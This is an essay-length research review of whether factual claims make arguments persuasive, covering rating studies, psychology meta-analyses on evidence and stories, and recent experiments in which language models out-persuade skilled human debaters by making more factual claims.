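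Breum and colleagues report no measure of what the workers already believed about climate change. Every argument took the same side, but prior beliefs could still affect which style the workers preferred. Someone who accepts the science may think a summary of the evidence makes the strongest case, whereas a committed sceptic may distrust the evidence and respond better to being treated with respect. If most of the workers already accepted climate change, the ranking is a poor guide to what would persuade a sceptic.

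The researchers also didn't fact-check the arguments. Llama 2 could have invented figures, and workers paid $0.40 per judgement had little reason to look them up. The ranking therefore shows how much people liked arguments that seemed informative, whether or not the information was correct. Given the size of the gap, I expect the preference for informative arguments over jokes and anger to replicate, but this design can't show how much of that preference comes from checkable claims.

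### Arguments written from retrieved evidence

Researchers can vary factual content more directly by giving a model outside documents to write from. Hua and Wang (2018) tried this in *Neural Argument Generation Augmented with Externally Retrieved Evidence*, before models could write fluent arguments. Their system searched Wikipedia for sentences related to a ChangeMyView post, generated short phrases as talking points, and then wrote a counterargument. Hua and Wang trained and tested it on replies to 12,549 posts about politics.

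Three trained judges rated arguments for 30 posts on a scale of 1 to 5. Some arguments were written by the full system, some by a simpler model trained without evidence, and some were just retrieved Wikipedia sentences strung together. The lengths in the last column are averages over the whole test set.

| Source of the text | Grammar | Informativeness | Relevance | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
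| Retrieved Wikipedia sentences | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 151 |
| Full system, writing from evidence | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 88 |
| Simpler model without evidence | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 35 |

The judges rated both kinds of text that used evidence as more informative and more relevant than the text without it, most likely because the simpler model's arguments had very little content. More than 75% of them contained a stock response such as "I don't think so", compared with 16% of the full system's. The judges agreed moderately well, with Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure like kappa) between 0.48 and 0.60.

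The judges didn't rate persuasiveness, so these scores don't show that evidence made the arguments more convincing. An informative text can be a poor argument. For example, one post claimed that voting for either Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump was morally reprehensible. According to the retrieved text, people sometimes consider vote trading reprehensible under majority rule. This is a factual statement, but it gives the poster no reason to reconsider. A person answered the post much better without offering any facts, by asking why someone shouldn't vote for the candidate closest to their own values while admitting that neither was ideal.

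Writing quality also complicates the comparison. The full system produced arguments with more content but worse sentences than the simpler model's, so raters asked about persuasiveness might have preferred either. Modern models can add content without writing worse sentences. A researcher could ask one to argue the same point with and without retrieved sources, match the two versions for length, and ask people which is more convincing. Breum and colleagues suggest extending their experiment by letting the model search for information, but the result would bear on their ranking only if raters judged persuasiveness rather than informativeness.

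### Readers' impressions of policy messages

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2022 that compared how model-written and human-written messages affected readers' impressions and attitudes. One experiment tested messages supporting a ban on smoking in public places on 1,203 Americans, and the other tested messages supporting a ban on assault weapons on 2,016. For each policy, an OpenAI model (GPT-3 or GPT-3.5) wrote 50 messages and members of the public wrote another 50. The human writers supported the policy, followed the same instructions as the model, and competed for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive message. A control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

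Participants rated their message's author from 0 to 100 on a list of qualities. Models scored 3.6 points higher than human authors for being well informed and 3.5 points higher for being logical. They scored 7.3 points lower for anger and, in the assault weapons experiment, 9.4 points lower for vivid storytelling. In that experiment, 94% of those who read a model-written message thought that a person or group of people had written it.

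The messages that made a better impression didn't change attitudes more. The table shows how much each kind of message changed support for the policy relative to the control group, in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Policy | Model-written | Human-written | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.3 (−1.6 to 2.1) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |

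Seeming factual may still make a message more persuasive. The gap in impressions was small, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect in attitudes, and other qualities of the human messages may have offset it. Bai and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which multiplies the gap in an impression by the strength of the link between that impression and support for the policy. If readers see model authors as 3.6 points better informed, and each of those points goes with 0.11 points more support, the model's messages gain about 0.4 points. The analysis attributes roughly the same gain to readers' belief that the author used more facts and evidence. Human messages gained 0.6 points from seeming unique and 0.7 from seeming original.

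I wouldn't put much weight on these estimates. Readers rated the author after reading the message, so being persuaded may have led some of them to conclude that the author was well informed. Bai and colleagues also warn that this kind of analysis can't establish causes.

Nobody counted the facts in the messages, so we also can't tell from the ratings whether the models' messages contained more of them. The models' messages did sound more formal. They used more long words and scored 83 on a measure of analytical language, compared with 59 for the human messages. "I" and similar pronouns made up 0.01% of the models' words and 0.66% of the humans'. The models' messages were also longer, averaging 237 words compared with 200. Readers could easily take such impersonal prose to be well informed, even if it contained no more evidence than a message based on personal experience.

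Studies differ on how the style of model-written arguments compares with that of human ones. A survey by Noels and colleagues reports that Palmer and Spirling found model-written arguments about US politics easier to read and more positive than human ones. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the models' messages were slightly harder to read than the human ones and about equally positive. The survey also reports that El Baff and colleagues had language models rewrite ineffective arguments in a style meant to appeal to liberals or conservatives, and that people rated the new versions as significantly more effective. This suggests that style can raise ratings without any attempt to add facts, although the rewriting may have changed the content too.

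In an exploratory analysis, Bai and colleagues found that model-written messages had more effect on people who already leaned towards the policy, so the climate raters' unknown beliefs may have affected their ratings. For each extra point of initial support, the effect grew by about 0.05 points, so someone who started at 80 would move about 3 points more than someone who started at 20. The human messages had no such pattern. Perhaps a dry, analytical case mostly appeals to people who are already sympathetic, but the researchers tested several possible moderators, so this result may not replicate.

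The same experiments tested whether people can pick out persuasive messages. For each policy, 300 supporters read five model-written messages and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade. The chosen messages shifted attitudes by 0.9 points more than unselected ones, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 1.9. If that estimate is right, selection increased the average effect by about a third, which is useful, but the data are also consistent with no improvement.

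### How much raters disagree

Bamberger and colleagues also ran a human study, which illustrates how noisy persuasiveness judgements can be. They used arguments that Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, wrote in favour of a total ban on single-use plastics. The model couldn't look anything up, so the arguments may have contained invented facts. The researchers selected 50 pairs of arguments, and US residents each picked the more persuasive argument in ten of them. The final sample was 288 people who had passed two attention checks, and each pair received about 58 votes.

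Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. To see what this means, suppose a share p of people prefer one argument. Two randomly chosen people then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.56 when p is about 0.67, so people split roughly two to one on the typical pair. If chance agreement is 0.50, the corrected value is (0.56 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.12, which is close to the reported alpha.

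Raters agreed much more in the climate study than in the plastics study. Their kappa of 0.52 implies a typical split of about 86 to 14. This is probably because an angry argument is easy to tell from an informative one, whereas the plastics arguments all came from the same model and made the same case in a similar tone. The high agreement may therefore reflect how different the styles were more than how well people can judge persuasiveness.

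In the plastics study, human raters often disagreed even when a model's choices strongly favoured one argument in a pair. The study sorted pairs by the difference between the two arguments' Bradley–Terry scores, which were estimated from the choices of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. Human raters agreed 58.4% of the time when the scores were close and 58.3% of the time when they were far apart. For pairs in between, they agreed 51.5% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

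If people prefer one argument to another by two to one, a panel of three raters would pick the less popular argument 26% of the time, and a panel of five would pick it 21% of the time. Dönmez and Falenska used three raters per pair, and Habernal and Gurevych used five. Their pairs probably differed more than the plastics arguments did, so their error rates may well be lower. A cut-off like the one in the climate study would also discard most of the data, because if ten people judged each pair at that split, at least eight would agree only about 30% of the time.

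Researchers can still detect a preference for facts despite this kind of noise, because random differences between raters average out over enough votes. But the noise limits how well that preference can predict an individual's choice. In the plastics study, the more popular argument in each pair received 65% of the votes on average, so always guessing the more popular argument would correctly predict a given person's choice only about two times in three.

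Researchers might prefer to use a language model as the judge partly because individual people disagree. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human majority on 36 of the 50 pairs (72%). Bamberger and colleagues also compared the model with each human rater in turn, and in 84% of cases it matched the remaining raters at least as well as that person did. The 84% counts every case in which the model and the person made the same choice as a success for the model, so I estimate that a coin toss would score about 67%. The 72% is more informative, but with only 50 pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, and all the pairs concern a single policy.

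## Experiments with written messages: statistics, stories and number of arguments

Psychologists have long tested what changes people's minds by writing two versions of a message, randomly assigning each reader to one of them, and measuring the readers' attitudes afterwards. In these experiments, adding evidence usually makes a message somewhat more persuasive, but statistics have little or no advantage over stories. The version that readers rate as more persuasive is often not the one that changes attitudes more.

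### When more arguments help

Much of this research builds on the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. On the central route, people weigh the arguments, and their attitudes depend on how good they find those arguments. On the peripheral route, people rely on cues that take little thought, such as the author's expertise. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an introductory guide, lists the number of arguments as one of these cues.

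People take the central route only if they have both the motivation and the ability to examine the arguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) gives the example that people are more motivated when buying a house than when buying detergent. In the model, elaboration is a matter of degree, so most readers use both routes to some extent.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the two routes by presenting undergraduates with a proposal to require a comprehensive exam for graduation. The researchers told some students that their university might introduce the exam the next year, and others that it might do so in ten years, after they had left. They also varied the strength of the arguments and the expertise of the source. Students with a personal stake responded mainly to the arguments, while the others responded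 mainly to the source. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann) reports a similar experiment with magazine advertisements, in which argument quality mattered more to involved readers and celebrity endorsers mattered more to uninvolved ones.

Petty and Cacioppo (1984) varied the number of arguments in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*. In their first experiment, students read three strong arguments, three weak ones, or all six. Students with little at stake agreed most with the six-argument message. Among students with a lot at stake, adding the three weak arguments to the three strong ones did not increase agreement.

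In the second experiment, the messages had either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite it as evidence that people who follow simple rules agree more with nine arguments than with three. The full pattern is an interaction, meaning that the effect of adding arguments depends on the other two factors:

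| Reader's personal stake | Nine strong arguments instead of three | Nine weak arguments instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Low | More agreement | More agreement |
| High | More agreement | No gain, and if anything less agreement |

Suppose a council adds six weak arguments to its case for a 20 mph limit, such as the claim that the new signs would look smart. Someone who lives in another city may notice only that the council has a lot of reasons. A resident who drives those streets every day will probably read the reasons, find most of them silly, and wonder why the council has nothing better. Adding six good arguments instead would help with both readers, because the outsider would still be impressed by the length of the list and the resident would have more good points to think about.

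A worker who compares arguments about physical education for a few cents has little at stake, so under the model they may use the number of reasons as a shortcut, which could mislead researchers. But the workers in the study by Habernal and Gurevych had to explain every choice, which probably made them read more carefully than an uninvolved reader would.

### What makes an argument strong

Strong arguments in these experiments were often more factual, but they were better in other ways too. In the 1981 experiment, the strong message relied on statistics and other data, including a claim that the exam had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak message relied more on opinions and examples. One of its arguments was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. This argument is weak partly because it rests on a single case and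 partly because the exam probably had little to do with the job.

Petty and Cacioppo also chose their arguments by testing them, and counted an argument as strong if people who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts. This is a sensible way to test whether readers are thinking about the content, but it doesn't explain what makes an argument good. It also makes the claim that strong arguments persuade careful readers nearly circular, because strong arguments are defined by careful readers' favourable response.

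Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, distinguish between how desirable a policy's promised effect is and how good the grounds are for believing it will occur. The original materials mixed the two. In the speed-limit case, "fewer broken legs" is more desirable than "smarter signs", however much evidence there is for either. The injury figures from the next town are evidence of how likely the benefit is. Facts mostly provide this kind of evidence, so a strong argument in Petty and Cacioppo's sense may owe its strength to a benefit that readers care about rather than to the evidence.

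The 1984 experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about factual claims, because one argument can contain five claims or none, and nobody counted the claims in the messages. The experiments give two explanations for any finding that longer lists of facts persuade more, including the later results on the number of claims in AI conversations. Readers may have weighed the facts, or they may have just noticed that there were many. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the quality of the facts as well as their number.

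### How much extra evidence adds

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments on the same question. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, re-analysed data from 30 meta-analyses, which covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared the effects of two versions of a message, for example with and without humour, on beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

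They express each difference as a correlation, r, between the version people read and how far they were persuaded. For two groups of equal size, the difference between the averages in standard deviations is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

An r of 0.10 corresponds to a d of about 0.20. If agreement on a 0–100 scale has a standard deviation of 25 points, the more persuasive version scores about 5 points higher. The last column of the table shows this conversion for the comparisons closest to factual content. The standard deviation is an assumption, so the point values are only a rough guide.

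| First version compared with second | Results combined | Mean r | 95% prediction interval | Approximate gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence or less | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 | 11.5 |
| Strong arguments or weak | 13 | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 | 9.7 |
| Arguments spelled out or left implicit | 18 | 0.138 | −0.113 to 0.372 | 7.0 |
| Source of information named or omitted | 13 | 0.072 | −0.112 to 0.251 | 3.6 |
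| Statistics or a story | 16 | 0.044 | −0.307 to 0.385 | 2.2 |

A prediction interval is the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. It is wider than a confidence interval, which covers only the average effect. For example, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones on average, but the prediction interval included negative values, so a new study could plausibly find the reverse. This was true of 28 of the 30 comparisons.

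The amount of evidence was one of the two exceptions. Its average effect was the second largest of the 30, and more than twice the median of 0.10. This is the best support from experiments with written messages for the idea that facts persuade, and it is consistent with the reasons people give for their ratings.

Still, "more evidence" is a loose category. The data come from Stiff's review, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, which combined studies of supporting information in general. A message with some evidence may persuade more than one with almost none, even if a tenth statistic would add little to a message with nine. The review also dates from the 1980s. O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that the averages in their data may be too high if researchers were less likely to publish small effects. Far fewer studies have tested whether putting numbers on a claim makes it more persuasive;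 O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded a meta-analysis of quantification because it had fewer than ten results.

### Naming sources and spelling out support

Advocates may worry that a detailed case gives opponents more to attack. If a council says "injuries fell in the next town" and adds the figures, the dates and the name of the report, a sceptical resident can question each of these details. O'Keefe's *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect* tested whether this worry is justified, and *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises the results.

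Thirteen of the studies compared messages that named their sources with messages that didn't. In Cathcart's 1955 study, both versions of a speech supported every assertion with evidence, but only one said who had supplied it and where and when it had appeared. Naming sources gave a small advantage on average, with a correlation of about 0.07. Because the evidence stayed the same, this design isolates the effect of naming the source better than the forum data on links do.

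These studies mostly used sources that readers would respect. The few studies of low-quality sources had inconsistent results, so citing an obscure website might not help. The studies also don't show whether readers value a source because they could check it or because it makes the author seem careful.

Another 18 studies varied how fully the message explained its reasoning. For example, Munch, Boller and Swasy (1993) tested advertisements that did or didn't state why the evidence supported the claim. The fuller versions were more persuasive, with a correlation of about 0.14. That is twice the correlation for naming sources, although the estimates are too uncertain to be sure which effect is larger. This suggests that some of the persuasive effect people attribute to "facts and detail" comes from explanation. Adding a sentence on why slower cars injure fewer people might help the speed-limit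 argument with figures as much as adding a footnote to the injury data.

In the same summary, messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than messages that ignored them, with a correlation of about 0.08 across 42 studies. Messages that mentioned opposing arguments without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages (−0.05 across another 65 studies). Adding information therefore doesn't always make a message more persuasive, at least when some of it favours the other side.

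### Statistics compared with stories

The experiments on the amount of evidence don't show whether the evidence has to be statistical. A story about one injured child is also a kind of evidence, and it may persuade some readers more than the injury rate does. Allen and Preiss (1997) combined 15 studies that compared statistics with stories and found that statistics were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.101.

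Later analyses find a smaller difference or none. O'Keefe and Hoeken re-analysed Allen and Preiss's data and found a lower correlation of 0.044, with a confidence interval from −0.051 to 0.139. Their random-effects method assumes that the true effect varies between studies, and so gives small studies relatively more weight. If Allen and Preiss weighted studies more strictly by size, a few large studies in which statistics did well could explain their higher figure. Xu (2022) combined 65 comparisons with 13,113 participants, about seven times as many as in Allen and Preiss's data, and found a correlation of 0.016, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.045. Statistics and stories did about equally well on both health and other topics.

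Xu's average is precise enough to rule out a large general advantage for either statistics or stories, but an average near zero can combine large effects in opposite directions. The prediction interval for Allen and Preiss's data runs from −0.307 to 0.385, or from roughly 16 points in favour of the story to 21 in favour of the statistics on the same assumed scale. Differences in the quality of the stories and statistics probably explain some of this variation.

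Whether statistics or stories are more persuasive may also depend on the outcome measured. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. It suggests that beliefs and attitudes, like the effect of statistics, depend mainly on thinking, while intentions depend more on feelings. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, report something similar for environmental messages. Stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on the circumstances and was stronger when the figures were local.

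If that split is real, an analysis that pools all outcomes would find little difference because the two effects would cancel out. The split would also fit the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which information did well at changing attitudes and worst at getting signatures. However, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared outcomes within 317 studies of 22 message variations and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Evidence type could be an exception, but there is reason to be cautious about a split found in separate analyses of different sets of studies.

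Some apparent disagreements come from the choice of comparison group. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, report correlations of 0.17 between reading a story and holding beliefs consistent with it, and 0.19 for attitudes. These effects look much bigger than those in the other reviews because, as O'Keefe and Hoeken point out, Braddock and Dillard's control groups read no comparable message. The results show that a story is more persuasive than no comparable message, but statistics could work just as well as stories.

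Reviews that compare stories with other kinds of message find much smaller effects. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.063 across 25 studies. Stories had a significant effect in audio and video but not in print. O'Keefe and Hoeken re-analysed the same data and found a significant average advantage of 0.055 for stories in print. Either way, the advantage in print is small, and a new study could easily find the opposite.

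These experiments compare statistics with stories, but most writers can use both. A council can open with the injured child and then give the injury rate. Research on the amount of evidence suggests that adding facts to a story would usually help, even if neither kind of evidence is more persuasive than the other on its own.

### Respect from political opponents

*Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies of how people win respect, rather than agreement, from their political opponents. Opponents had more respect for someone who based a moral or political view on personal experience, especially an experience of harm relevant to the issue. People on both sides had expected facts to work best.

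Besides surveys in which people judged imaginary opponents, the researchers examined face-to-face conversations about guns, comments on YouTube videos about abortion, and 137 interview transcripts from Fox News and CNN. People seemed to respect speakers who described their experiences because this made them look rational, since it is easy to see why someone who has suffered harm would want to prevent it. It is also harder to deny that someone had an accident than to answer one statistic with another, and in moral disagreements people were less inclined to doubt an experience than a fact.

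Respecting someone is different from being persuaded by them. The driver who opposes the 20 mph limit may understand and respect a man more if he supports it because a car hit his daughter, and be more willing to talk to him, without agreeing with him any more than before. She could also be persuaded by the figures from the next town while thinking that the official who recited them was cold. The studies by Kubin and colleagues are therefore compatible with facts being better at changing attitudes.

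Respect could still make persuasion easier later, for instance by keeping an opponent in the conversation long enough to hear the figures. Testing that would require measuring attitudes over several exchanges. The studies show that people can be wrong about what facts will achieve, even when predicting their own reactions to an opponent.

### Ratings and actual persuasion

People may misjudge what persuades if they also misjudge what earns respect. *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence* (Hoeken, 2001) measured both how persuasive readers thought the evidence was and how far they accepted the claim it supported. Statistics convinced readers more than an anecdote did. But across the three types of evidence, the persuasiveness ratings didn't fully match the effects on acceptance, so using the ratings alone would have led to a somewhat different conclusion.

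One experiment can't settle how often this happens. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* reports a correlation of 0.41 across 40 results, and its abstract concludes that ratings are useful for developing campaigns. But those results mostly compare people rather than messages. A correlation of this kind shows that people who rate a message highly also tend to agree with it afterwards, not that the message with the higher average rating persuades more.

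An invented example shows how persuasiveness ratings can correlate with agreement across readers and still be higher for the version that produces less agreement. Three people read the speed-limit argument with figures, rate it 5, 6 and 7 out of 7, and end up with agreement scores of 40, 50 and 60. Three others read it without figures, rate it 4, 5 and 6, and end up at 50, 60 and 70. Across all six readers, ratings and agreement have a correlation of 0.45, but the version with figures has the higher average rating (6 compared with 5) and the lower average agreement (50 compared with 60).

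Prior opinion could easily produce this correlation. A smoker who already plans to quit may find an anti-smoking advert convincing and then quit, while a committed smoker may dismiss it and keep smoking. Their ratings would predict their behaviour even if the advert had no effect on either.

In *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe (2018) tested whether ratings of persuasiveness can identify the more persuasive of two messages. He collected 151 comparisons in which researchers had measured both the ratings and the actual effects of two messages. The message with the higher rating was more persuasive in 58% of them, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. Within 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' ranks on the two measures was −0.05, or practically zero.

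A hit rate of 58% in 151 comparisons is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 66%. The real uncertainty is probably greater because some studies contributed several comparisons, which could also be why the hit rate is a little above chance while the average within studies isn't. Ratings may be of some use for picking messages, but they are right much less often than campaign designers who rely on them would hope.

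The actual effects are hard to measure, which is part of the problem. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that most choices of wording or format make little difference. If the better of two messages has a true advantage of r = 0.10 and 50 people read each, it will come out ahead in the experiment only about 84% of the time, so even a perfect rating would seem wrong in about one case out of six. Noise of this size can't reduce a perfect rating's accuracy to 58%, but it could make a moderately good rating look almost useless, particularly if many of the pairs had almost no true difference.

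Several researchers replied in the same journal. Noar, Barker and Yzer objected that the studies differed greatly in design and in how they measured ratings, which makes a single hit rate hard to interpret. In some studies, for example, readers rated whether a message would affect them, while in others they rated whether it was convincing in general. Davis and Duke pointed to public health campaigns that had worked after planners used ratings to develop them. This evidence is weaker because the messages that planners rejected might have worked equally well.

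An older defence is that high ratings lead to persuasion, rather than the reverse. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed responses to fear-based messages and found that the data fitted this order better. But in two of its data sets, with 202 and 204 people, everything was measured at one time, which makes the order of events difficult to establish. Even if a person's favourable judgement of a message helps to persuade them, ranking two messages by their average judgements could still give the wrong order.

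In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either control videos or adverts against vaping in a three-week trial. At each of four visits, they measured how open the participants were to vaping. The adverts got higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit and left participants less open to vaping by the last. Ratings of an advert's likely effect on behaviour predicted openness to vaping better than ratings of how well it held attention or made people think.

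*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a later study that itself relied on ratings, cites this trial as evidence against O'Keefe's criticism. The trial only partly addresses that criticism. It compared two sets of messages, and the set rated higher was also more effective, but telling a professional anti-vaping campaign from control videos is much easier than choosing between two competent adverts. Most of the other results are correlations between individuals, which are open to the original objection.

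The same distinction applies to ratings of factual arguments. Raters may well be right that an informative case for climate action persuades more people than an angry one, because the two are so different, but they are less likely to identify the better of two similar arguments. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the messages that supporters picked as most persuasive had little or no advantage over the rest. Raters' preference for a version with one more statistic is therefore weak evidence that the statistic changes minds.

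## Experiments with AI conversations: the number of factual claims

Conversations with language models vary far more in factual content than most written messages, because a model can make three checkable claims in ten minutes, or it can make forty. In the largest experiments, the versions that made more claims also changed attitudes more. When an AI had to argue without evidence, its effect on people who believed a conspiracy theory fell by about two-thirds. But none of these experiments varied only the number of claims, and they imply very different effects for each extra claim.

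### Eight persuasion strategies

In their 2025 experiments with 76,977 UK adults, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 language models. These ranged from open models small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most capable at the time. Conversations could last two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

In each conversation, the model followed one of eight prompts, chosen at random:

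- **Information:** present many facts and pieces of evidence.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the policy to values the listener already holds.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the listener's views before arguing.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially people like the listener.
- **Debate:** use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament.
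- **Combined:** use any of the above, or none.
- **Basic:** be as persuasive as possible.

The information prompt moved participants by 10.60 percentage points relative to the control group, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34 points. The second-best prompt beat the basic one by about 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

This ranking may reflect the abilities of language models more than the merits of the strategies. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, so its stories may be weaker than a person's, and a canvasser who spends several turns listening has fewer left for arguing. But the random assignment shows that asking these models for facts worked better, on average, than asking them for anything else on the list.

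### From prompts to claims

The prompts led to different numbers of claims, so the researchers compared the average number of claims per conversation with participants' average final agreement for each prompt. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more agreement (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so it is very uncertain how closely persuasion follows the number of claims across prompts.

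These results depend on GPT-4o's counts. To check them, Hackenburg and colleagues had two professional fact-checkers count the claims in 198 messages. The average of their counts had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's. The researchers chose messages with evenly spread counts from 0 to 10, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a sample of typical messages would. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the counts are equal. If GPT-4o counted two claims wherever a person counted one, the correlation could still be perfect, but the slope per human-counted claim would be 0.60 rather than 0.30. The counts seem good enough for comparing one prompt with another.

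Training a model to persuade also increased the number of claims it made. In one method, a second program (a "reward model") predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and the chatbot sent that reply. For two open Llama models, this added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect and 1.15 claims to the average conversation. Fine-tuning the same models on persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

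To summarise the relationship across all conditions, the researchers first predicted the average number of claims for each combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation. They then added that prediction to a regression of participants' final attitudes, and compared its fit with two others. The baseline regression used only prior attitudes and the study. The upper bound also included the best available prediction of attitude change for each condition. In effect,

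share explained = (fit with claims − baseline fit) / (upper-bound fit − baseline fit)

With invented fits of 0.704, 0.700 and 0.709, the share would be 0.004 / 0.009, or 44%. Hackenburg and colleagues report the same figure for all conditions, and 75% for models that companies such as OpenAI had trained themselves. Both figures are shares of the differences between conditions and leave out the much larger differences between individual people, so they don't mean that the number of claims explains 44% of why a particular person changed their mind.

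The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive features. In the conditions they predicted to be most persuasive, the AI shifted attitudes by 15.9 points and made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 5.6 claims across all conditions.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

If AI is persuasive because of its facts, people who know a lot about an issue and argue well should be able to compete with it. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in text conversations about ten UK policies. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all used the information prompt from the earlier experiments.

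The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group of human persuaders shifted attitudes relative to a control group and how much further AI shifted them.

| Persuaders | Number | Selection or preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
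| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. Even so, no individual had an estimated effect above AI's average. The coached debaters are a subset of the uncoached ones, and the last row compares them with AI in the same experiment. On that basis, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points rather than 4.6.

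The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have helped slightly or not at all.

AI's lead over human persuaders didn't depend on how the humans said they had argued. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, values or open questions than on facts. AI's lead over these conversations was still 6.0 points, and they were no more persuasive than those in which the persuader reported relying mainly on facts.

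### AI at human speed

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI took less than a second to write one more than five times as long. The researchers tested whether speed and length explained AI's lead by using a constrained AI that had to match the debaters on both.

Delaying the replies was simple, but the models often ignored instructions about length. The researchers therefore adjusted each model's target every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the model's average so far, and p the share of the data they had already collected, the next target was

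target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

If a model had averaged 60 words per message halfway through and the goal was 51, the new target would be (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words. This adjustment kept the overall average close to the debaters' average, although individual messages could be longer or shorter.

The constraint reduced AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12.

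Participants also rated the constrained AI about 11.8 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Ratings of how well it understood them fell by 6.8 points, and enjoyment by 6.4, while it seemed more human by 7.5 points. So participants noticed the loss of information most, as one would expect if information gave AI its advantage. But a partner who sends two sentences after a minute and a half could seem less informative for reasons other than the number of facts, and the drop in enjoyment shows that the constraint affected more than information.

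In the comparison across 13 conditions, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness among the human conditions and 90% among the AI conditions, about the same as overall. The relationship therefore doesn't just reflect a difference between people and AI. In a regression that excluded the constrained AI, people and AI that made the same number of claims were about equally persuasive.

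The number of claims seems to explain why AI is more persuasive at full speed than at human speed, but not why the constrained AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation. The constrained AI made about 12. The debaters may have chosen more relevant claims or responded better to what the other person wrote. When the regression includes the constrained AI, people do 1.4 points better than their number of claims would predict, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) narrowly includes zero.

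### Taking the facts away

A more direct test is to forbid the AI to use facts, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did in *Just the Facts*. US adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model summarised the theory in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI that tried to change their mind, and rated their confidence again.

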